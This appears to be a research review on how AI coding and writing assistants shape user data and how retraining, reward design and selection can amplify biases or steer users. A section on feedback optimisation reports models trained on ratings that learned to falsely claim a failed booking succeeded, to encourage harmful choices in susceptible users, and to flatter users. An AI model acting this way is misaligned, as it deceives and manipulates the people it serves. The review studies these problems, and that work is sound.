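If someone uses a writing assistant for a year and then writes an essay without it, the essay could still contain habits picked up from the assistant. It would count as human-origin data, meaning text or code that a person produces without an assistant's suggestions. Whether the habits remain depends on how long the influence lasts, and the opinion experiments were too short to show this. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

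Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for longer. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT for creative tasks. Everyone then worked alone again on day 7 and about a month later. In one task, students listed unusual uses for an everyday object. The table shows the average similarity between answers within each group.

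| | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone unaided | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 6, last day with ChatGPT | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity had disappeared by day 7, but its answers were still more alike than the other group's on day 30. This suggests a lasting habit, though the evidence is weak. The final test used only one object, a sponge, and the gap in similarity was wider on day 30 than on day 7, whereas one would expect a habit to fade over time. In the other task, inventing product features, the gap had already shrunk to 0.02 by day 7.

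A week later, the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment wrote a second essay without AI. The share of text the detector flagged now differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the two groups, and the essays were again no more alike. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, because these students had used AI for one session rather than five days. An AI detector could also miss a small change, such as a new preference for one of two ordinary phrases.

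Some learning may have lasted. A week later, the group that had been allowed to use AI scored 0.21 SD higher on a knowledge test and wrote essays that graders rated 0.24 SD higher, although chance could plausibly explain either result (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The benefit seemed to depend on how students had used the AI. Those who had it do the work for them, probably fewer than ten students, wrote first essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations still scored somewhat higher on the test. An assistant can therefore influence people's later writing through what they learn from it, as well as through the habits they pick up.

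Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers had to learn a programming library that was new to them. Those who had AI help while learning did much worse on a later test without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work. The test measured what they had learned, not whether their later code kept the assistant's patterns. To measure that, researchers could give two groups suggestions that favour different but equally good ways of opening a file, switch the assistant off, and compare the groups' code a few weeks later. If the groups still differed, code that programmers write without an assistant may still be influenced by one.

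## Whether repeated retraining settles down

If suggestions change the code that each new model learns from, successive models may become more and more alike, swing back and forth, or drift towards an extreme. Most of what researchers know about this comes from mathematical results, which can cover any number of rounds of retraining but hold only under stated assumptions about how people respond.

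### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. They describe people's response with a distribution map, a function that takes a model and returns the data that would arise if a company deployed it. For an autocomplete tool, the map takes the model's parameters and returns the mix of code that programmers would write while using it. The company can observe the map's output only for models it has deployed. The map depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model always leads to the same data, whichever models came before it.

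Their name for retraining is repeated risk minimisation, because each new model has the lowest possible average loss on the data from the previous one. The loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction missed. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data it brings about, each round works like this:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model has lower loss on the data a stable model brings about, even if another model would do better on the data it would bring about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower loss when each is measured on the data it brings about.

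Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's prediction. With made-up numbers, suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the model predicts 50%, and each extra point in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the real chance. A prediction of about 64% then comes true, so the model is stable because retraining doesn't change it. The optimal model predicts 75%. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 instead of 0.230) because a more biased coin is easier to predict. An autocomplete model could lower its error in the same way by pushing programmers towards whatever pattern is already common, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Ordinary retraining isn't designed to find such gains, since each round takes the latest data as given.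 Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for suitable losses, stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly to the model.

### The condition for convergence

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εL / γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit. It would be zero if programmers ignored every suggestion, and it grows as the model influences their code more. The smoothness, L, limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient of the loss, which training uses to update the parameters. It is small if rewriting a few lines of code barely alters what the model learns from them. The strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is small, very different autocomplete models fit the same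 code almost equally well, so a slight change in the code can change which one training produces.

The condition works because it brings any two models closer together when each is retrained on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two new models is at most εL/γ times the distance between the old ones. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce any initial difference to less than a thousandth of its size. If it is 0.9, about a third of the difference could remain after ten rounds.

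Above the threshold, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is one half or more and 1 if it is lower. A model that predicts 1 produces zeros, so the next model predicts 0, which produces ones, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists because the outcome jumps suddenly at one half, and the economists excluded jumps of this kind in their 1954 argument. This loop alternates because each prediction pushes the outcome the other way. Programmers who accept suggestions make the outcome match the prediction, so retraining is more likely to keep moving an assistant in one direction.

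For values only slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be hard by any method. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that in the worst case it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. They consider a fast general method unlikely. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model. But the hard cases have many parameters that affect one another, so we can conclude little from the result about a single choice between two ways of writing a line.

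The condition for convergence is easier to meet when some of the data comes from outside the loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026) show in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the quantity that must stay below 1 falls from εL/γ to (1 − α)εL/γ. If half the data comes from outside, retraining can still converge at twice the sensitivity ε.

The release schedule also matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that frequent small updates, like Cursor's, and rarer, larger ones can both converge under the same condition. Frequent updates work best when the model has little influence on the data, and rarer ones converge faster when it has more.

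No one can simply check whether a product like Copilot meets the condition. Large neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that log loss, which language models use, isn't strongly convex even for simple models unless the developer adds a penalty term. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between models forever at any sensitivity above zero.

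### What happens to a real preference

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a different approach that also covers models with a large influence on their data. Hardt assumes that part of what people choose doesn't depend on the deployed model, and calls this part the stable signal.

The version that best fits autocomplete uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Even odds have log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 27% chance has log-odds of −1. Suppose that programmers who use a model choose one of two options with log-odds of

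s + b × (the model's own log-odds)

Here s is the stable signal, and b is the feedback strength, meaning how strongly the model's leaning carries over into what people write. A model trained on enough of this code learns to produce each option as often as programmers do, so the sum is also the next model's leaning. If b is between −1 and 1, the leaning converges to

s / (1 − b)

Suppose that, without an assistant, 55% of programmers would choose the newer of two equivalent coding idioms, so s is 0.2, and that b is 0.8. The first model learned mostly from old code and produces the newer idiom only 12% of the time, which is a log-odds of −2. Programmers who use this model write the newer idiom with log-odds of 0.2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4, or 20% of the time, and the next model learns to do the same. Further retraining raises the share to 28%, 37% and 44%, and the fifth round takes it just past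 50%. The share then rises ever more slowly towards 73%, which is a log-odds of 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.0.

The first model's bias fades because each round of retraining keeps only 80% of it. But the preference also feeds back through the model. Each round adds 0.2 in log-odds and keeps 80% of what earlier rounds added, so the total approaches 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.128 + ... = 1.0. A mild preference of 55% therefore ends up looking like a strong one of 73%.

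The table shows how this depends on b, with the same preference and the same first model.

| Feedback strength (b) | Final log-odds | Final share of newer idiom | Rounds to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 88% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 98% | 8 |

At b = 1, the model's whole leaning carries over, and programmers' preference adds 0.2 to the newer idiom's log-odds every round. The newer idiom reaches 50% after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and 98% after 30. Its log-odds grow without limit, so no stable model exists. If programmers have no preference (s = 0), the newer idiom stays at 12%, and the first model's habit looks exactly like a preference among programmers.

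When b is above 1, how often the first model uses each idiom determines which one takes over. At b = 1.2, the newer idiom takes over if the first model produces it more than 27% of the time. If the first model produces it only 12% of the time, the newer idiom disappears, even though most programmers would have chosen it.

### Keeping strong feedback under control

Developers often use regularisation, a penalty on large values during training, to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. Hardt shows that it can also tame feedback. For squared loss and a penalty of strength δ, the next prediction is

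(s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

so for positive b, retraining converges whenever b is less than 1 + δ.

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 2 minutes and 1 minute, and b is 1.5, so the predictions would grow without limit without a penalty. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 4 and 2 minutes. With δ = 2, they settle at 1.33 and 0.67 minutes. Neither pair matches the stable signals, but the first prediction is twice the second in both. Retraining therefore recovers only the signal's direction, meaning the relative sizes of its values, while their overall size depends on the penalty and the feedback. For a single choice between two idioms, the direction is which one programmers prefer.

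This formula doesn't apply directly to a language model, because with log loss a penalty doesn't simply divide the log-odds by a constant. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that, in general, adding regularisation until retraining converges may remove the meaningful stable models and leave only uninteresting ones. That doesn't happen in Hardt's simple case, where the penalty only rescales the signal and anyone who knows b can undo it.

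The other remedy is normalisation, which rescales all the predictions by the same factor after each round to keep their overall size fixed. Hardt proves that their direction then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive b, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. When feedback has nine times the weight of the signal, the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within 14 degrees of it after 20 rounds.

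The exception matters for the two idioms because they involve only one choice. A model can point only towards the newer idiom or the older one, so a first model that favours the older idiom points in exactly the wrong direction. Normalisation sets its leaning to −1, retraining with b = 0.8 gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and normalisation returns it to −1. Normalisation therefore makes permanent a habit that would otherwise have faded. The guarantee is more useful across thousands of choices, because a model is very unlikely to be wrong about all of them in the exact proportions that would point it in the opposite direction.

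Both remedies work best when feedback is equally strong for every choice. With an assistant it probably isn't, since programmers in the study of 21 Copilot users accepted suggestions far more readily at some moments than at others. Suppose programmers have a stable signal of 0.3 for how to open a file, with b = 0.2, and a signal of 0.1 for how to name a variable, with b = 0.9. Unaided, 57% would choose the favoured way of opening files and 52% the favoured naming style. After many rounds, the shares are 59% and 73%, so the weaker preference now looks stronger. In Hardt's analysis of uneven feedback, each choice likewise gets its own scaling, and even the direction can change.

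### Where the assumptions may fail

The log-odds formula assumes that people respond gradually to the model's leaning, which may be wrong for an assistant that always shows its likeliest suggestion. Suppose that 36 of 100 programmers accept whatever it shows, and 55% of the other 64 choose the newer idiom. If the first model favours the older idiom, the assistant never shows the newer one, which then appears in only about 35 of 100 files, so every later model favours the older idiom too. If the first model had favoured the newer idiom, that number would have jumped to about 71, and later models would have kept favouring the newer idiom. With the same 55% preference among the other programmers, an initial lean towards the older idiom persists whenever more than about 9% of programmers accept anything they see. Farina and Perdomo note that such jumps are common wherever a decision depends on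 whether a prediction crosses a cutoff, as when schools offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low.

Every option also has to remain in the data. If an idiom disappears, its log-odds are no longer finite and the formula can't bring it back. Hardt requires every kind of context to remain too. Deployment can make some kinds of file much rarer without violating this requirement, but if programmers stop using a software library altogether, later training data won't show how they would have liked to use it.

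Real datasets also contain sampling noise, which the worked example ignores. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on large enough samples still gets close to the stable model, but their proof allows only half as much sensitivity and requires a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of values describing each example. Hardt analyses the opposite extreme, where each deployed model yields only one example. For squared loss, the average error vanishes if the training steps shrink at the right rate, while steps of constant size may leave some error. Noise matters more when b is 1 and programmers have no preference. Each sample then moves the 12% slightly up or down and nothing pulls it back, so one idiom can eventually die out by chance.

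The sample may also respond differently from the population. In the worst case in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), the sample fulfils a prediction that the wider population negates. GitHub's exclusion of business accounts from training data could produce a mild version of this. If individual users go along with a habit of the assistant's that business users dislike, the training data will make the habit look more popular than it is.

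Finally, the signal has to exist and stay the same. If programmers are indifferent between the idioms, s is 0, and with b below 1 the model drifts back to even odds. If their preference changes, the model lags behind. Suppose a new release of a library makes the older idiom the better one, changing s from 0.2 to −0.2. With b = 0.8, a model that has settled at 73% needs four rounds before it favours the older idiom. Lee and Zrnic find more generally that retraining on the latest data keeps up with slow changes in the outside world but can fail when they are fast.

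The assistant itself may also change people's preferences. If people keep habits from the previous model while using the current one, the distribution map does have a memory, and those habits add feedback. In the two-idiom example, carrying over 0.1 of the previous model's leaning as well as 0.8 of the current one's would raise the final log-odds from 1.0 to 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0, and the share from 73% to 88%.

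### Guarantees for any response

Farina and Perdomo prove that a form of stability is possible no matter how people respond, even if their behaviour changes abruptly. Their result covers any learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex.

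The stable object, however, is a mixture of the models from every round, and the company picks one at random each time it makes predictions. After enough rounds, no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data that results from using this mixture. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, training on all past data instead of only the latest round brings the predictions close to one half, which is also the optimal prediction.

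A provider would have to keep old models in service to use the result directly, whereas GitHub, for instance, replaces its next-edit model when it finds a better one. The algorithms that Farina and Perdomo analyse also need a convex loss, which large language models don't have. And a stable mixture can still misrepresent what people want. With b = 1 and no preference, every model is stable, including the one that produces the newer idiom 12% of the time. With b = 1 and s = 0.2, capping the log-odds does create a stable model, but its log-odds are at the cap, so it exaggerates the preference as much as the cap allows.

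### How strong the feedback is

No published study appears to have measured b for a real coding or writing assistant. Hardt's paper contains proofs but no product measurements. The closest measurement comes from online search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to test how a result's position affects clicks.

Acceptance rates, such as the 26% to 36% at Tencent, allow a rough estimate of b. The estimate assumes that this share of programmers take whichever idiom the assistant offers, that everyone else makes their own choice, and that the assistant offers each idiom as often as its model predicts it. A first model at 12% would then have about the same effect as a b of 0.2 to 0.3, and the formula would turn a 55% preference into 56% or 57%, much less exaggeration than in the worked example. A b of 0.8 would require about 80% of programmers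 to take whatever they saw. The estimate leaves out any influence on people who reject suggestions, and it doesn't apply to an assistant that shows only its most likely option. It may also be too low for agents that write whole files, if people check each line less closely.

A provider could measure b directly by randomly assigning programmers to two models that differ in how often they write the newer idiom. The difference between the groups' log-odds of writing that idiom, divided by the difference between the models' log-odds, is b. For example, if the models wrote the newer idiom 27% and 73% of the time, and the programmers using them wrote it 48% and 62% of the time, b would be about 0.28. Each kind of choice would need a separate estimate, since a value measured for ways of opening a file may not hold for variable names.

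## Whether training on acceptance rewards steering users

An assistant can influence what programmers write even if nothing in its training rewards that influence. It would be more worrying if training rewarded a model for changing what people do in ways that make their choices easier to predict or make them more likely to accept its suggestions. This is steering, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast with learning, in which a model gets better at predicting people as they already are.

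### Two ways to get a better score

They split a deployed model's error into two parts:

error after deployment = error on today's data + change in error because deployment alters the data

Ordinary training reduces error only on today's data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error once its effect on the data is counted, so it can fit today's data worse if deploying it changes the data enough to compensate. In the earlier coin example, the optimal prediction of 75% would have an error of 0.241 on the tosses that the stable model brings about, compared with the stable model's 0.230, so retraining would not select it. Its advantage comes entirely from steering, because deploying it makes the coin more biased.

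A stable model may also have influenced its data strongly, but retraining didn't choose it for doing so.

To find an optimal model, a company has to know how people would respond to models it hasn't deployed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) lists three ways to learn this: randomised experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of people's responses. Ordinary retraining may also reveal some of it. Hardt shows that, in the simplest linear case, three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback strength b, as long as people's responses follow the same rule throughout. A company could use that number to correct for its influence or to exploit it.

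### A reward that counts the next suggestion too

Assistants trained on acceptances maximise a reward instead of minimising prediction error, but the same distinction applies. Suppose 100 programmers each reach the same kind of gap in their code twice, a few weeks apart, and the assistant can suggest X or Y. They accept X 30% of the time on both occasions. They accept Y 25% of the time at first, but they pick up a habit from seeing it and accept it 45% of the time later.

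| Suggestion | Accepted the first time | Accepted the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Y | 25 | 45 | 70 |

Suggestion X gets a higher reward than Y, 30 to 25, if only acceptance of the current suggestion counts, but Y gets the higher reward, 70 to 60, if acceptance of later suggestions counts too. Y's reward is the same whether it is a better way to write the code, which programmers are glad to have learned, or just a pattern the assistant often produces.

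Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight. If the second occasion has weight w, the total reward is 25 + 45w for Y and 30 + 30w for X, so Y has the higher total when w is above one third.

A one-step reward can also end up favouring Y if enough programmers already have the habit, perhaps because an earlier version of the assistant suggested Y or because the assistant tried it at random during training. If more than a quarter of programmers have the habit, Y's average acceptance rate rises above 30%. The one-step reward then favours Y because it fits the existing habit, though it still gives Y no credit for teaching it.

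No choice of horizon, meaning how far ahead the reward counts, removes every incentive to influence people, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase the reward, but it can also expose the harm they do. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, so a one-step reward favours it and a longer one may not. The equivalent for a coding assistant might be a suggestion that looks right at a glance but fails when the program runs.

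*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which a recommender trained for long-term engagement pulled users' preferences towards the same point. A recommender with a one-step objective did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, whose baselines include how preferences drift under random recommendations, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse.

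### How selection can restore a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how a second layer of selection can lead to steering even when a company trains on one-step rewards to avoid it. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

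In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it one point at the next step, much as Y gives up some acceptances now for more later. The researchers rewarded agents only for the current step, so the agents should have learned not to cooperate. With ordinary training, they almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned from the one-step reward, but agents that happened to cooperate received the later benefit, so they scored well and were more likely to be copied. In large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behavior.

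This happened even when the outer loop compared scores after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current score already includes the benefit. A one-step learning method without an outer loop learned the same correlation and kept cooperating in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. The outer loop made its predictions more accurate, but it also made the simulated readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so it shows that selection can amplify such drift but doesn't measure how large the drift is among real readers.

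One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves agents between copies of the environment so that an agent's actions later benefit a different agent. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Long A/B tests as an outer loop

An A/B test between versions of an assistant also adds a layer of selection on top of training. Judging from Krueger and colleagues' results, this may restore the incentive to steer users, but no one appears to have tested it.

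Suppose a company trains two versions on one-step rewards, and by chance one suggests X and the other Y. If each programmer keeps the same version for a month, the test includes the second round of acceptances, and the version that suggests Y wins 70 to 60. If the company instead reassigns programmers at random before the second round, only half of those who then see Y have learned the habit, so their acceptance rate averages 35% and the versions tie at 60. Random reassignment therefore works like context swapping.

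A test that ends after the first round favours X. But programmers arrive with habits from the version already in use, so short tests also favour candidates that resemble it, even if programmers would come to prefer another one.

This kind of selection is much weaker than training. GitHub tried about 30 candidates over one summer, and choosing the best of 30 provides at most about five bits of information (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). That is unlikely to produce a complicated strategy for changing users, but a simple difference between candidates, such as a preference for one idiom, could still affect which one is chosen.

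### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by today's standards. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the positive and negative ratings, then repeated the process.

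In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to encourage these users and leave out the risks. This second case is steering, because the model changed what users did, which earned it better ratings later, although the conversation lasted only two turns.

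In a therapy-like scenario, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users even when they were only 2% of the population, while treating everyone else appropriately. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead of lying to them.

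The researchers chose scenarios where they expected such problems, and they describe the scenario about harmful choices as unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much over its level with one or two steps. The experiments show that training can produce manipulative strategies when users reward them, but not how often real users do so.

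### What real users rewarded

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on real users' reactions. Users could mark a response with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received them 28% more often than the version trained with none.

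That version also became more cheerful and began saying goodbye unnecessarily. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the model exploited this existing habit. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and their share of the model's messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for long-term use would probably have discouraged this, so it looks like a result of rewarding short-term reactions. The experiment did not test whether the model also changed what users liked.

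In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI also used A/B tests in deciding whether to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the test results looked good and the company released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

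Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four employees who said this version stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily return covers a longer period than a rating of one answer, so this is the closest public example of an outer loop favouring a behaviour that keeps users coming back. It isn't clear evidence of steering, because people may have liked flattery all along, in which case the update satisfied an existing preference rather than making users easier to please.

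Even without such an update, ratings can favour responses that influence users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a language model and flagged those with the potential to disempower the user, roughly meaning that they could weaken the user's judgement or control. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to produce more such conversations. However, people choose when to leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical.

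### Reasons steering may stay weak

Training has less opportunity to reward steering users in autocomplete than in a chatbot. Cursor Tab's reward, for example, depends mainly on how the user responds to the current suggestion, and the company replaces each version within hours. If a suggestion leads users to form a habit over several weeks, a later version receives the resulting rewards, and training never reinforces the suggestion that started the habit. Training could reward longer-term outcomes, but Han and colleagues note that user retention can be much harder to model than an immediate reaction.

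Many users also share one model, so when one person learns a habit, their later acceptances are mixed with those of thousands of others. Hardt and colleagues prove, in a simplified market, that a company has the most power to change people's behaviour when it can fully personalise its decisions, which a model that treated everyone alike could not do. However, the 2% result shows that a shared model can learn to treat users differently based on context. A coding assistant also has context, from open files and sometimes from notes about the user.

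Competition can make steering less profitable. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a company can cause by changing its algorithm. They prove that the gain from steering over ordinary training is at most proportional to this power. In one of their models, two companies offer interchangeable services and users always choose the better one, which reduces each company's power to zero. When there are many companies and each has little power, the market approaches a performatively stable model. If the companies colluded, they would choose a performatively optimal one.

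Real programmers probably don't switch assistants that readily. In the two-period example, a programmer leaving before the second round has the same effect as a lower w, so teaching the habit increases total reward if more than a third stay. Competition can also make companies focus more on keeping users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Both usefulness and habit can help a company reach such a goal.

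### Whether a deployed autocomplete has done this

Cursor, GitHub, Tencent and JetBrains do not report this kind of steering in the published accounts of their assistants, so it has not been demonstrated in a deployed autocomplete. JetBrains saw users adapt when it blocked some suggestions, but that doesn't show that training or selection favoured the adaptation. The companies also don't describe a test that could detect steering, and a higher acceptance rate alone can't show it.

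A company could test for steering by selecting one version of its assistant for immediate acceptances and another for acceptances over a month. It would give each version to a random group of programmers for several months, then move both groups to the same third model. If the group that had used the second version then accepted that version's most common patterns more often than the other group did, selecting for acceptances over a month had favoured a version that changed the programmers.

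## What chains of learners do to small biases

A habit can change as it passes from one model to the next, even if training never rewards steering, because models don't copy their examples exactly. Where the examples are few or ambiguous, a model's output, like a person's, depends partly on tendencies it already had. If each learner's output becomes the next learner's examples, those tendencies act again at every step, and a bias too weak to notice in one learner can determine what the chain eventually produces.

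Researchers call this process iterated learning. They first used the idea to explain how languages change when each generation learns from earlier learners, and later applied it to language models.

### Why chains drift towards what learners expect

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of learners who follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible answer before seeing any examples. It updates these probabilities using the examples it receives, and the result is called the posterior. The learner then samples from the posterior, picking an answer at random in proportion to its probability, and uses that answer to produce examples for the next learner.

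Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share the same prior, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a particular answer approaches that answer's prior probability. The first learner's examples eventually stop mattering, because they enter the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. The main condition is that the chain can eventually get from any answer to any other. For example, if the possible answers were two languages with nothing in common and speakers never made mistakes, every learner would keep the chain's first language.

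Suppose each learner sees 10 pieces of code that open a file, and x of them use the newer of two idioms. Beforehand, the learner considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. By a standard formula that Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, apply to word learning, the learner's average estimate of the newer idiom's share is

(x + 1) / 12

which is the same as adding two imaginary examples, one of each idiom. If the previous learner used the newer idiom with share p, then x is 10p on average, and subtracting one half from both sides gives

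next share − 50% = (10/12) × (p − 50%)

The expected gap from 50% therefore shrinks by a sixth each generation. Chains that start at 90% average 83%, 78%, 73% and 69% in the next four generations, and 56% after ten.

These are averages over many chains. Because the learners sample, the share in a single chain keeps changing instead of settling at 50%. After many generations, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, which is what the learners assumed at the start.

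A chain of sampling learners reveals their bias without exaggerating it. If the learners gave one of two answers a prior probability of 55%, the chain would eventually produce that answer 55% of the time. In Hardt's log-odds model of retraining, by contrast, a 55% preference could grow to 73%, because each round added the preference to what the model already produced.

### When learners pick the most probable answer

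Biases grow if learners always choose the most probable answer instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish show this with two languages that partly overlap, and the same arithmetic works for two ways of naming variables. Suppose a learner has to decide from a single name whether a project uses the "file_name" or "fileName" style. Half of all names are single words, such as "path", and look the same in both styles. For the other half, programmers use the wrong style 5% of the time. Every learner starts with a slight bias toward underscores, giving them a 60% probability.

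With sampling, the chain uses underscores 60% of the time in the long run. A learner who picks the most probable answer chooses underscores whenever the name is a single word, because the example then provides no evidence about the style. A chain that uses capitals therefore has a 52.5% chance of switching to underscores in each generation (50% from single words and 2.5% from mistakes). A chain that uses underscores switches back only after a mistake, which has a 2.5% chance of happening. In the long run, the chain uses underscores 52.5 / (52.5 + 2.5), or about 95%, of the time. Any prior preference for underscores between 50% and 95% gives the same result, so even a 51% preference leads to 95% use.

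Chains exaggerate a small bias more when each learner sees fewer examples. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as a real language assigns verbs to patterns of endings. Their learners weakly preferred regular languages. The four languages that put every meaning in the same class had a combined prior probability of only 2.3%. When each learner saw ten examples and picked the most probable language, chains spent 58% of the time in those four languages. With three examples, they spent 84% of the time there.

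Small biases are exaggerated when each learner has to choose between whole answers. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable answer, but a language model can learn a share instead, such as 60% underscores. Reali and Griffiths's analysis implies that learners who pass on their best estimate of a share stay closer to the middle than learners who sample one, at least with a uniform prior and ten examples. An assistant may therefore exaggerate biases less because of its training than because the editor shows only its most likely suggestion.

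### Chains of people

Experiments that pass material from one participant to the next, known as transmission chains, give similar results with people. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes one with 32 chains of nine students each. The students learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another, then predicted heights for a set of widths, and those predictions became the next student's lessons. The first student in a chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Whatever the starting point, nearly all the chains (28 of the 32) ended with a rising line. Three ended with a falling line, so the students' shared expectation of a rising line was strong but did not always prevail.

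A bias can also be invisible in a single generation. Reali and Griffiths showed 30 students six objects ten times each, every time with one of two invented names. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they seemed to copy the frequencies they had seen. They chose a name 3.6 times if it had appeared 3 times out of 10, and 4.7 times if it had appeared 4 times. Only six students stuck to one name for every object.

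The researchers then used the same task in ten chains of five students. By the fourth generation, every student used a single name for each object. The average in the first experiment did not show this tendency, because it can stay near 3 out of 10 while individual learners move towards 0 or 10. Returning from those extremes is hard because, in the model that best fitted the data, a name missing from all ten examples has only about a 0.3% chance of coming back on each choice.

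Chains don't always remove variety, however. Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains in which the first participant saw ten coin flips, nine of which landed the same way, and then predicted the next ten. People expect coins to be fair, and nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails and the chain stayed at the extremes, perhaps because later participants concluded that the coin was loaded.

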